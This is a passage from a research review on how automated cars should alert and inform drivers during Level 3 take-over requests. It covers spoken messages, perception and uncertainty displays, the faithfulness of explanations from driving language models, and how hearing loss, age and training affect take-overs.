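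The evidence on explanations before the drive is mixed. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe a study in which drivers trained to use an automated system had better-calibrated trust and reacted faster in emergencies that required them to take over. In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues examined whether knowledge of a partially automated car helps drivers decide when to take over. Zhang and colleagues report that, in that study, a system manual did not help.

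Practising may teach people more than reading does, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this. If practice does teach more, China's requirement to inform users through manuals, websites and screens would do less for safety than a short training drive.

Level 3 research has also studied how drivers take over, not just what they remember. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021), in *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, examine how drivers' knowledge of the system's limits affects the take-over. Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver’s roles*, had 32 younger and 24 older drivers take over on a test track in situations beyond the automation's limits. This tests advance explanations much better than a questionnaire does, because a driver can know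 a rule and still fail to use it in time.

### Do drivers need to know why?

Many papers on explanation start from the idea that drivers need to know why they must take over, but "why" is ambiguous. It can mean what is on the road, such as a closed lane, or why the automation cannot cope, such as a map that does not include the temporary lanes.

The evidence that giving a reason improves driving comes from the message "Obstacle ahead", which describes the road. None of these experiments shows that people drive better through a take-over because they know what is wrong with the automation. At the lane closure, "cannot read temporary layout" would explain the take-over request but would not help the driver.

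The exceptions are cases where the state of the car is part of the hazard. A driver who hears that a front camera has failed might reasonably stop relying on the automatic emergency brake. A driver also needs to know if the steering is faulty, because that changes how the car will respond.

A driver who gets no reason for a request and looks up to see an empty road might doubt the request and hesitate. However, the participants in the study by Wiehr and colleagues did not trust the car significantly less when they got only a beep. Four take-overs in an hour cannot rule out that doubt builds up over months of unexplained requests, but an explanation after the event might prevent that just as well as one during the request, without using any lead time.

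People's preferences are a poor guide to what a take-over message should say. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite research in which people agreed most on the need for an explanation in near-crashes and emergencies, and less in ordinary driving. Near-crashes and emergencies leave the least time for an explanation, but the car can usually give it a minute later.

### Three messages for the lane closure

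The tone and the picture of hands on a wheel already convey the take-over request, so the few words of the voice message at the lane closure can describe the situation instead. The three messages below name the cause, the locations and the action.

| Message | Speaking time | What the driver still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "Roadworks ahead" | 0.8 s | Which lane is closed, and that a car is overtaking |
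| "Lane closed, car on left" | 2.0 s | How far away the cones are, and when the left lane will be free |
| "Brake, then move left" | 1.6 s | How long to wait before moving left |

"Roadworks ahead" is the only one that fits the word budget of three words at 80 km/h with seven seconds of lead time. It also resembles the message that drivers preferred in the experiment of Koo and colleagues. But it could be dangerous here because it leaves out the most important fact, the overtaking car. A driver who hears it and sees only the back of a lorry may well change lanes early and pull out into that car.

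"Brake, then move left" is good advice if the driver times it well. Suppose the driver starts braking at 4 m/s² after the average take-over time of 2.72 seconds. The overtaking car is then clear about 4.5 seconds after the request. The driver has by then slowed to about 55 km/h and has about 60 metres, or four seconds, left to change lanes. Without braking, the driver would have only two seconds.

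The weak point is the word "then", because the message does not mention the overtaking car and so does not tell the driver what to wait for. A quicker driver who brakes after two seconds and moves left one second later would steer into that car's path when it is less than five metres behind.

"Lane closed, car on left" is probably the best of the three messages with seven seconds of lead time. It covers both things the driver has not seen. It also fits how people behave under pressure, since a driver who cautiously brakes will be doing the right thing. It is half a second too long only if the driver cannot listen while putting the tablet down.

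With only four seconds of lead time, "Brake" is the only word worth saying, and the car should already be slowing down by itself. Firm braking takes 62 of the 89 metres to the cones, which leaves the driver just over a second to get a foot on the pedal.

This ranking rests on arithmetic and on experiments with other messages, and a direct test could overturn it. The roadworks simulator of Sun and colleagues would suit such a test well. The test would give each driver each of the three messages and a plain beep at several lead times, with the cones hidden behind a lorry, and count the crashes.

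## Experiments on showing what the car perceives and where it is unsure

A picture can stay on the windscreen or dashboard for the whole drive, unlike a spoken message. A driver who looks up could then see which vehicles the car has detected, where it plans to go and how sure it is.

### How a detection becomes an icon

In the lane-closure example, the car approaching on the left would reach the display in five steps:

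1. **Sensing.** Cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the surroundings, as Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, describe. At this stage the overtaking car is a patch of pixels and some radar reflections.
2. **Detection.** Software combines the recordings into an object with a type, position, speed and confidence score, for example "car, 40 metres behind, 120 km/h, 0.83".
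3. **Filtering.** The software drops objects that score below a threshold and tracks the others from moment to moment.
4. **Prediction and planning.** The software estimates where each object will go next and plans the car's own path around it.
5. **Drawing.** The display shows a standard car icon on a dashboard map, or a box on the windscreen or a screen that lines up with the real vehicle.

Most of the car's uncertainty never reaches the display. Objects with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.55 can appear as identical icons, while an object just below the threshold doesn't appear at all. Lowering the threshold makes the display show more vehicles that don't exist, and raising it makes the display miss more real ones.

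The icon can also be out of date. The overtaking car gains about 11 metres every second, so if the five steps take half a second, the icon will be five or six metres behind the real vehicle unless the software corrects for the delay.

Designers can restore some of the lost information, but this gives drivers more to take in. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites a comparison in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing other road users' predicted paths increased mental load.

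### The 2026 experiment on silent failures

A display of what the car has detected might reveal an error the car has not noticed. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator with 48 people aged 23 to 42. The simulated car was Level 2, so the participants had to supervise it. They all knew driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, and they practised on one silent failure beforehand.

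The car then drove around a city and headed for a hazard six times without any warning. Three of the hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, were in plain view, and the other three, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board, were hidden at first. Half the participants drove by day and half by night. Each had one of four windscreen displays, with 12 people per display.

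| Display | In normal driving | In a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boxes | Coloured, labelled boxes around detected pedestrians, vehicles, obstacles, lights and signs | No box around the hazard |
| Planned path | A green line showing the next three to five seconds, with a shaded safety margin | The line runs into the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and line | A missing box, a line into the hazard, or both |

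Turning the wheel more than ten degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10% of its travel counted as a take-over. The simulator then paused, so the experiment did not measure how well people drove afterwards. In the paper, "takeover lead time" means the time drivers had left when they took over, not the lead time after a take-over request.

Drivers took over in 186 (85%) of the 218 events the paper counts, with 1.1 seconds left on average. The 48 drivers had six events each, which should give 288, so the count leaves out about a quarter. The display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Light and visibility mattered much more. Drivers had about 0.6 seconds less at night than by day, and 1.1 seconds more when the hazard was in plain view.

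The case for the displays depends on a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third. After each event, participants rated their own situation awareness in a ten-item questionnaire. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each display raised awareness compared with no display, and how strongly awareness predicted success. The product of these two estimates is the indirect effect, which is the display's influence on success through awareness. Any remaining influence of the display is the direct effect.

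| Display | Effect on awareness | Effect of awareness on success | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.840 | 0.512 | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.638 | 0.512 | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.409 | 0.512 | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.19 |

The numbers are on a statistical scale, not percentages. All three indirect effects are significant, but none of the direct effects are. Only the boxes had a significant indirect effect on the time drivers had left; the planned path's effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.051).

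Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays help by raising awareness. But the total effects, which the paper does not emphasise, are less encouraging. When the display shows the planned path, a negative direct effect cancels out the gain through awareness, although the estimate of the direct effect is so imprecise that it may be noise.

A bigger problem is that participants rated their awareness after they had caught or missed the hazard. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian will naturally feel that they understood the situation, so success may have raised the ratings rather than resulted from greater awareness. The paper acknowledges that knowing the outcome can bias such ratings. The analysis can't rule out this bias, because the experiment could randomly assign displays but not awareness.

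By the paper's calculation, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so the lack of a significant direct effect doesn't prove that the displays are useless either.

Boxes alone gave significantly higher awareness than boxes and path together, perhaps because the combination was cluttered. The two displays with a planned path raised trust instead, by about 16 and 21 points on a scale where answers ran from 0 to 91. This is a little worrying, because the trust was poorly calibrated: the car had just driven toward six hazards without detecting them.

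The paper also contradicts itself about night driving. Its discussion describes a "night-time vigilance effect" with higher awareness, but its results show lower awareness at night.

### A missing box at Level 3

The experiment's results apply only partly to Level 3, because a driver who is watching a film notices neither the pedestrian nor the missing box. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Louw and others in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly after silent lane-keeping failures and strayed out of their lane more often. The 48 participants also had good reason to expect failures, while a Level 3 driver might go for years without one.

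The result applies best to a Level 3 driver who happens to look up. Suppose the driver spots a motorcyclist without help and sees no box around them. The driver can tell from the missing box that the car may not have detected the motorcyclist, which could be enough to justify taking over without a request.

However, a missing box is informative only if the car normally draws a box around every motorcyclist. If the designer omits boxes around distant or harmless vehicles to reduce clutter, a missing box could mean that the car failed to detect a vehicle or that it judged the vehicle harmless, and the driver may have about a second to decide which.

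The basic limit of all such displays is that a car cannot highlight what it has failed to detect, so the driver has to notice that something is missing. Showing the planned path partly avoids this problem, because a green line running through a pedestrian is easier to notice than a missing box. However, the path did no better than the boxes in the experiment.

Boxes might even make an undetected hazard harder to see. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) cites two studies in which boxes around hazards made people less likely to overlook those hazards, but warns that large or prominent images can make it harder to see the road beyond. If both effects occur together, boxes would help drivers notice the hazards the car detects but hinder them from noticing those it misses, so the overall value of boxes would depend on how often the car misses a hazard.

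The display's task is easier after a take-over request. At the lane closure, it could mark both the overtaking vehicle and the hidden cones. The silent-failure experiment did not test this, because its drivers never received a request.

### Showing how sure the car is

When a car detects that its perception is poor, it can show this to the driver instead of displaying icons that imply certainty. This suits fog, which weakens the sensors gradually. It does not help when the car misperceives something but estimates that its uncertainty is low. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) notes that a Level 3 system has to diagnose its own poor performance, and an uncertainty display depends on the same self-diagnosis.

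The main experiments with drivers date from the 2010s. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers an uncertain face when the situation was unclear (*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, 2013). Helldin and colleagues used seven bars on the instrument panel the same year. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues describe that experiment in *Automation Transparency* (2019), then report their own test of a heartbeat display.

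| Experiment | Display | Take-over | Attention | Trust or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beller and colleagues | Uncertain face | More time left before a collision when the automation failed | Better situation awareness | Higher trust |
| Helldin and colleagues | Seven bars | Faster | Drivers looked away from the road for longer | Lower trust |
| Kunze and colleagues | Heartbeat with a number | Safer, but not significantly faster | More looking at the road in fog | More effort |

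All three displays improved take-overs in some way, but their effects on attention and trust differed. Drivers with the seven bars apparently used them to decide when they could look away, doing so when the bars showed high certainty. This is reasonable for a Level 3 driver, and they still took over sooner than drivers without the bars. Lower trust may also be appropriate, because drivers should trust the car less when it is having difficulty.

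The heartbeat experiment comes closest to a real Level 3 take-over. Its 34 participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a British motorway while they did a visual search task on a tablet. The fog varied over 20 minutes, and for one group a heartbeat on the dashboard rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. At the end, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane while another vehicle was passing on the right. This is nearly a mirror image of the lane-closure example. The car issued its only take-over request seven seconds before it would have hit the stopped vehicle.

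At their closest, drivers with the heartbeat were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it. They also swerved less sharply. Their first input came after 2.1 seconds instead of 2.4, a difference that could be due to chance. In the last 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points. Drivers without the heartbeat did not significantly change where they looked, although the fog was just as thick.

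The heartbeat was tiring, though. Before the take-over request, drivers spent 12% of their time looking at it, and they disliked having to keep checking it. They reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear air.

The heartbeat was at its maximum for 40 seconds before the request, so the improvement may have come from early notice rather than from information about uncertainty. A single chime 40 seconds ahead might have achieved the same without all the checking, but the experiment had no group that heard one. A driver who keeps watching the road because the dashboard shows uncertainty is also doing some of the supervising that Level 3 is supposed to remove.

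More detail does not clearly help. In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) showed drivers separate uncertainties for different functions of the car. Less experienced drivers benefited most, and interviews suggested that extra workload limited the benefits.

Newer work leaves most of these questions open. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested confidence cues on 26 pedestrians deciding whether to cross, not on drivers. The 2026 silent-failure experiment left confidence scores off its boxes to avoid overloading people. Repeating the heartbeat experiment with a plain early chime for comparison would be useful.

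### How software produces an explanation

The car can draw a box around an object once it detects it, but to give a reason such as "lane closed", its software must also work out which facts matter. Several methods can do this, and for a Level 3 car they have to be judged by how quickly they produce an answer and how often the answer is wrong. Atakishiyev and colleagues survey most of the methods below. The delays and errors in the table are inferred from how each method works, not measured.

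| Method | How it works | Main source of delay | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure clustering | Simulates many possible futures and describes what the bad ones have in common | The number of simulations | The simulated road differs from the real one |
| Decision tree | Answers a series of yes-or-no questions and reports the route taken | Very little | A tree that imitates the driving software may disagree with it |
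| Attention map | Marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output | The driver has to interpret coloured patches | It shows where the influence came from but not why it mattered |
| Counterfactual test | Removes an object from the image and checks whether the output changes | An extra run for every object | The edited image may be unrealistic |
| Language model | Writes a sentence about the scene | Writing the sentence, then reading or hearing it | The sentence may be fluent and false |

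*Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) presents a method of failure clustering designed specifically for take-overs. At the lane closure, the car might simulate 100 ways the next few seconds could go and score each outcome. The software groups outcomes with similar scores and counts how often each group occurs. A group that is likely and bad is a probable failure. The software then looks for the shortest combination of simple statements that describes that group, such as "lane closed" and "ahead".

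Running more simulations makes the result more reliable but takes longer, and Tabrez and colleagues note that the number must leave the driver enough time to regain awareness. They expected a short phrase naming the object and its direction to work better than a full sentence, but the paper is a proposal and reports no tests with drivers.

Language models produce the most natural explanations, but some of these are plainly wrong. Atakishiyev and colleagues showed the model Video-LLaVA six short driving videos and asked about each. It answered three ordinary questions correctly but failed on three difficult ones. When asked why a car was turning left, it replied that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic, although the car was turning right. In another video, it mentioned a red light where there was no traffic light. When a car drove through a red light, the model explained that the light had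 turned green.

A driver would not normally ask trick questions during a take-over. But the model in these tests only watched videos and had no access to the driving software's decisions, so it could describe a plausible reason for an action without knowing the real one.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the system's decision. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which makes the system drive better. A stated reason could be useful in training without being why the car turned.

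Several new driving models generate a written reason before they produce a path, so researchers can test whether the reason is faithful. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models by changing the written reason, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", while keeping the camera images the same. If the reason drives the decision, the path should change too.

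Since any change of wording might shift the path a little, they also tried paraphrases with the same meaning and calculated

effect of the changed meaning = D(edited) − D(paraphrase)

where D is the average distance between the new path and the original one. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The most sensitive model, Alpamayo-1.5, moved by 0.64 metres when they rewrote its decision, compared with 3.28 metres for blank cameras, or about 19%. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to having their text deleted or replaced with dots than to a change in its meaning.

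Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' paths matched their stated directions. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes in one data set, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. This comparison may be somewhat unfair, because a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend still ends up further left. But bends probably don't explain why Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only a centimetre apart at the median.

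Conversely, *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes earlier work in which small changes to the camera image altered a related model's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its stated reason stayed the same.

One remedy is to train for consistency. Foutter and colleagues check five links in each explanation, such as whether the description matches the scene and whether the path matches the stated reason. Each link scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and the scores multiply:

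F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

One broken link therefore makes the whole explanation fail. A trained critic estimates the scores, and training with it improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing method for aligning reasons with actions. A faithful explanation must pass all five checks, but passing them does not prove that it is faithful, because a model could still choose its path some other way and generate a consistent explanation alongside it.

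*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) instead takes reasons from the internal record of a rule-based planner, including the rules in force, the options it considered and its safety checks. Those reasons are faithful to the planner, but the method uses them to train another driving model, which could still learn to write good reasons without basing its driving on them.

A take-over request may be easier to explain faithfully than a steering decision. Regulation 157 already requires the car to record broadly why it issued the request. A fixed phrase linked to the exact trigger, such as "roadworks", would take almost no time to produce and could not contain a made-up reason.

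### Is a wrong explanation worse than none?

Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that an explanation system should describe the scene as it is or give no explanation, instead of a convincing but fictitious one. When the car drove through the red light, a driver who looked up and got no explanation might have wondered whether the car had detected the light. The false explanation "The light turned green" would have removed that justified doubt.

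A language model could hide a silent failure in the same way. Suppose it detects a motorcyclist in the camera image and writes "giving way to motorcyclist", although the planning software has not registered the motorcyclist. The motorcyclist is there, but the car is not giving way, and the message would persuade the driver not to intervene when intervention was necessary.

Wrong explanations can also discourage people from relying on a car that drives well. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024) found that explanation errors lowered passengers' ratings of the car's driving even though the driving was identical.

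The obvious reply is that silence causes crashes too, so what matters is how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose a correct message prevents five crashes per 100 take-overs, as in the earlier illustration, and a wrong one causes 30. If a share e of messages is wrong, the message is worth giving when

5 × (1 − e) > 30 × e

which means that fewer than one message in seven may be wrong. The figure of 30 is a guess, but the calculation shows that an explanation needn't be perfect to be worth giving. It also shows that one persuasive error can cancel out several useful messages.

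If the car wrongly reports a vehicle on the left, the driver waits or brakes for no reason, which is usually less dangerous than a false report that the lane is clear. A cautious system could therefore report the vehicles it detects and never announce that a lane is clear. It could also check each fact separately and drop the doubtful ones, much as *Seeing Is Not Steering* checks stated facts against the scene.

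Before a take-over request, an explanation has to match what the car is acting on, and it can be useful even if it is wrong about the road. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put a sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 mph and accelerated. They suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have let the person in the car recognise the mistake and step in. After a request, a message such as "car on left" has to be true, but it doesn't matter whether that car had anything to do with the request.

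## Experiments on different drivers and different senses

A driver with hearing loss may not hear a spoken warning such as "car on left", and a 70-year-old may need longer than a student to act on it. Most experiments report averages, which hide such differences.

### What each sense can carry

A take-over request can convey urgency, the direction of a danger and the cause of the handover, but no single channel conveys all three well. The table below includes head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen, and augmented reality, which aligns that information with the real road, for instance by outlining a vehicle. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

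| Channel | Urgency | Direction | Cause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Good | Possible, if it comes from one side | None | Noise or hearing loss can mask it |
| Speech | Good | Good | Good | It takes time to hear, and the driver must know the language |
| Vibration in the seat | Good | Possible, once learned | None | Thick clothing or the car's own vibration can mask it |
| Dashboard | Weak | Good | Good | The driver has to look down at it |
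| Head-up display | Moderate | Good | Good | The driver has to look up first |
| Augmented reality | Moderate | Very good | Moderate | It can cover part of the road |

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) points out that pictures carry a lot of information but work less well when another task occupies the driver's eyes. This is normal at Level 3, so a picture needs a sound or a vibration to go with it. Scent, which Wang and colleagues tried as an early reminder, is too slow for an urgent request.

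Replacing an urgent sound with a soft one also changed drivers' reaction times in two preliminary studies for the *PADA-AD Test*, a standard method for assessing take-overs, although the studies had only six and ten participants.

People usually respond faster to signals that combine senses. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment on all seven combinations of sight, sound and touch, in which all three together produced the fastest responses. The usual explanation is that people can process signals from different senses partly in parallel. A second signal also helps if the driver misses the first.

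A display can also present its information in steps. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (2026) compared a display that showed what was happening, why, and how to respond all at once with one that first showed what was happening and added the why and how later. People looked at the stepwise display less often, but for part of the time it showed less information. They were watching a video rather than driving, so the experiment does not show which version would help someone drive.

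### "Left", "right" and "look"

A single spoken word can convey a direction. In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (Arabian, Goodridge and Merat, 2025), 48 people used a simulated Level 2 car at 60 mph (97 km/h). The screens went blank for at least four seconds, then showed a stationary vehicle three seconds ahead and a lorry blocking the lane on one side. A voice said "left" or "right" in the matching ear, or "look" in both. The directional word named the free lane in one drive and the lorry's lane in the other.

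| What the driver heard | First steering | First steered the right way | Strongest sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Look" | 0.93 s | 86% | 4.3 m/s² |
| The side of the free lane | 0.51 s | 94% | 3.6 m/s² |
| The side of the lorry | 0.55 s | 95% | 3.7 m/s² |

Naming a side saved about 0.4 seconds and prevented more than half of the wrong first turns. It made little difference which side the word named, although drivers found hearing the free lane less demanding. The blank screens make this experiment more relevant to Level 3 than most Level 2 studies are, because the drivers had to catch up with what was happening on the road.

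However, the researchers had explained what the word meant before each drive, and participants had practised 12 times. A driver who has not learned the rule could take "left" to mean "go left" or "danger on the left", and would steer into the lorry if they guessed wrong. "Car on left" takes 1.2 seconds instead of 0.4, but is much clearer.

Arabian and colleagues also played the word up to 0.6 seconds before the picture returned. Drivers then steered sooner after seeing the road, and the paper suggests that cars might give a visual signal slightly after the sound. The evidence for this is weak. By the paper's percentages, playing the word 0.6 seconds early cut the time between seeing the road and steering by only about 0.4 seconds, so drivers took longer to steer after hearing the word. The experiment also delayed the view of the road itself, not a warning symbol. The result therefore supports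 speaking early, but not delaying a warning symbol.

### Take-over requests without sound

More than 430 million people have disabling hearing loss. Chu and colleagues cite a study that found some hearing loss in 27% of 65,533 heavy-vehicle drivers, more often and more severely in the left ear. A sound from the left might therefore be a poor way to alert these drivers to a car on the left.

Chu and colleagues tested take-over requests that used no sound. Their 40 participants came from San José State University and had normal hearing, but half wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise. Roadworks blocked the middle of three lanes, and drivers travelling at 60 mph had about four to seven seconds of lead time. Other vehicles followed in the lanes on either side. Each driver took over 18 times, prompted by a picture, a seat vibration or both.

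| Content | Picture | Vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm | A red circle | The middle row of the seat, all at once |
| Instruction | A green arrow towards the safer lane | Across the seat in that direction |
| Information | A red car coming up behind a black one, on the left or right | Up the side where the car is approaching |

Drivers first touched a control after 1.38 seconds with both the picture and the vibration, compared with 1.61 seconds with the picture alone and 1.65 with the vibration alone. They began to steer after 2.13 seconds with both, compared with 2.50 with the picture alone and 2.55 with the vibration alone. The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure.

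This result is encouraging for drivers with hearing loss, but it does not show that they would do as well as others. The requests were silent, so the earplugs removed only background noise. Twenty people per group are too few to rule out a modest difference. Earplugs also cannot reproduce the habits, such as scanning the road more, of someone who has been deaf for years.

The results for content are more informative. Drivers reacted fastest to a plain alarm, by about 0.15 seconds, but they also drove most roughly when it came through both senses. The strongest acceleration in any direction averaged 9.1 m/s² with the alarm, 8.1 with the instruction and 7.6 with the information. Even the lowest figure is nearly twice the 4 m/s² of firm braking, no doubt partly because the researchers had told everyone to brake first. They did not measure collisions or lane choice, so the experiment cannot show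 whether the picture of an approaching car stopped anyone from pulling out in front of it.

Vibration was a poor way to give instructions. Drivers who felt only the vibration across the seat took 2.94 seconds to begin steering, the slowest time in the experiment. An earlier study of vibration alone found that vibrated instructions led to slower and rougher take-overs than a plain alarm. Some of Chu and colleagues' participants could hardly feel the vibration, while others found it too strong, so drivers should be able to adjust its strength.

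Warnings that used two senses helped people with and without earplugs, so a car could serve a deaf driver better without knowing that the driver is deaf. Under Regulation 157, however, a car may begin with a picture and a sound and wait until the fourth second to add a physical warning, so a deaf driver looking at a tablet could lose those four seconds.

### Older drivers

In *From young to old*, Martinez and Huang (2024) used a similar scene and the same three kinds of content, with seven seconds of lead time. Eleven participants were 18 to 29 years old and ten were 65 to 76. All of them watched a TED talk until the take-over request came, then tapped the brake after they had taken in the situation. The screen then went dark, and they answered one question on each level of situation awareness.

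The older group took 4.7 seconds to tap the brake and the younger group took 3.8. Their awareness scores did not differ significantly (2.1 and 1.9 out of 3). Older drivers seem to have understood about as much but needed almost a second longer to do so. A voice could say two words in that time, so an older driver needs either an earlier message or a shorter one. The older participants also drove five days a week and the younger ones three, so practice may have made up for some effects of age.

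The informative signal produced higher awareness (2.2) than instructions (2.0) or a plain alarm (1.9). However, one of the questions asked which side the nearest car was approaching from, and the informative signal included the answer. This makes the score a weaker test of general awareness, but it does suggest that drivers took in the most useful fact. Twelve of the 21 participants preferred to hear about the location of other vehicles and obstacles, and only two preferred instructions.

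Neither information nor instructions have a clear advantage in speed. Martinez and Huang found information slightly faster, an earlier study of 24 people found the reverse, and Chu and colleagues found no reliable difference. None of these experiments included a driver over 76.

The awareness scores may miss much of what makes a take-over difficult for older people, because Martinez and Huang stopped the simulation before anyone had to steer. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* that studies often find older people drive worse after a take-over request, especially if they were busy with something else.

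Older people may benefit most from signals that use several senses. *Age and Multimodal Signals on Smartphone Devices* (2024) found that signals using two or three senses instead of one improved older adults' responses more than younger adults'. *Impact of AR Head-Up Displays on Driver Performance and Safety* found that older drivers started with less control of the car but gained substantially from augmented reality, and that adding sound eliminated navigation errors. These results are only suggestive, because using a phone and following a route are easier than taking over from a car.

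### Three kinds of expertise

An "expert" could be someone who drives well, someone who has used the automation a lot, or someone who knows how it works. A person may have one kind of expertise without the others. A skilled lorry driver, for example, may have no experience of Level 3.

Driving skill is hard to study separately from age. *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance* (Muslim, Itoh and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 drivers under 45 with 20 older ones, but the older drivers had also held a licence for more than 25 years. The fastest average reaction, 4.7 seconds, came from older women who had used automation before, in a car that suggested changing lanes to avoid slow traffic. The slowest, 10.8 seconds, came from younger men new to automation, in a car that made no suggestion. Each of these groups had five people, and nobody had to hurry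 because there was no danger of a crash, so the experiment provides very little evidence about skill in an emergency.

Skill could still affect which message works best. Chu and colleagues note that drivers must use their experience to turn information about traffic into a manoeuvre, while an instruction lets them skip that step. A novice might therefore do better with "brake" and a skilled driver with "car on left". This is plausible, but testing it would require giving both messages to novice and skilled drivers of the same age.

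Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) measured how explanations affected drivers' expertise and confidence in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*. They taught racing to 41 licensed drivers who were new to it. Everyone drove a simulated race track, watched an automated car drive it, then drove again. While watching, the first group heard nothing. The second heard where to drive ("move the car to the left edge of the track"), and the third also heard why. The fourth heard why but saw where to drive as a green line on the track.

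The second and fourth groups moved about 0.3 metres closer to the ideal line than the first. The third group did not improve significantly more than the first, and its members described the instruction as overwhelming. This suggests that a car should show a position and explain the reason in speech, although a driver taking over has seconds rather than eight minutes to learn this. Self-rated expertise and confidence rose with no significant difference between the groups, even though the first had received no explanation, and neither rating predicted who moved closer to the line. Drivers who feel more expert after an explanation may therefore not drive any better.

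Experience with the automation has a clearer effect. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, recorded 304 take-overs by 104 people. Those who had taken over before and were familiar with automated cars had a lower risk of an unsafe take-over. But Ansar and Farooq identified unsafe take-overs by slow reactions, so their result is mainly about speed. It agrees with the meta-analysis, in which people were one second faster on their next take-over after the first.

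An experienced user could probably manage with a shorter message, as long as it still mentions the overtaking car.

There is almost no evidence on whether technical knowledge improves take-overs. *From Black Box to Transparency* reports that specialists value detailed explanations more than ordinary users do, but that finding concerns trust in AI systems. During a take-over, an engineer needs the same facts about the road as anyone else.

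### Practice before the first drive

Training can give people experience before they need it. In *Light Virtual Reality Systems for the Training of Conditionally Automated Vehicle*, Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues (2018) showed 60 people an introductory video about a Level 3 car. One group then read an eight-slide manual, while the others practised in a simple simulator or with a virtual-reality headset. Everyone then drove in a more realistic simulator, where they had to take over with ten seconds' warning.

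| Training | Average time to take back control |
|---|---|
| Manual | 5.15 s |
| Simple simulator | 3.17 s |
| Virtual-reality headset | 3.16 s |

Practice made take-overs two seconds faster, which is the time it takes to say "lane closed, car on left". The headset worked as well as the simulator, and a dealer could keep one in a showroom. However, the researchers measured only the speed of these take-overs and tested drivers straight after training, whereas a buyer might not receive a real request for months.

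Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023) also measured how well people took over. In *Is text-based user manual enough?*, 30 people with little or no experience of automation each used a written guide, a video guide or an interactive guide that let them practise. The three groups did equally well on factual questions about the system, but those who had practised moved their hands or feet soonest after an unscheduled request and controlled the car better. They also watched the road more when the automation was unreliable. After a request, they looked at the road no sooner than the other groups, so practice seems to have helped mainly with knowing what to do next.

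All three groups knew about the same number of facts, so factual knowledge cannot explain why one group took over better. This is evidence against the idea that technical knowledge makes a driver safer, and it is a problem for manufacturers who rely on a manual.

Some instruction teaches the wrong part of the task. *User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) compared both a manual and an interactive tutorial against basic information alone. Observers rated how easily people operated the car, from 1 (no problem) to 5 (needed help).

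| Change of level | Basic information | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| From manual driving to Level 3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| From Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| From Level 3 to Level 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The instruction made it easier to switch Level 3 on but not to step down from it, and stepping down is the closest of these tasks to a take-over. In a follow-up, *What and how to tell beforehand*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2020) found that instruction gave people a more accurate understanding of the automation and affected how well they operated it at first. A useful training drive should therefore include several take-overs as well as an explanation of the buttons.

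Training can teach drivers the part of a message that never changes, such as what the vibration means and which pedal returns control. The urgent message can then leave that part out and describe the current traffic instead.

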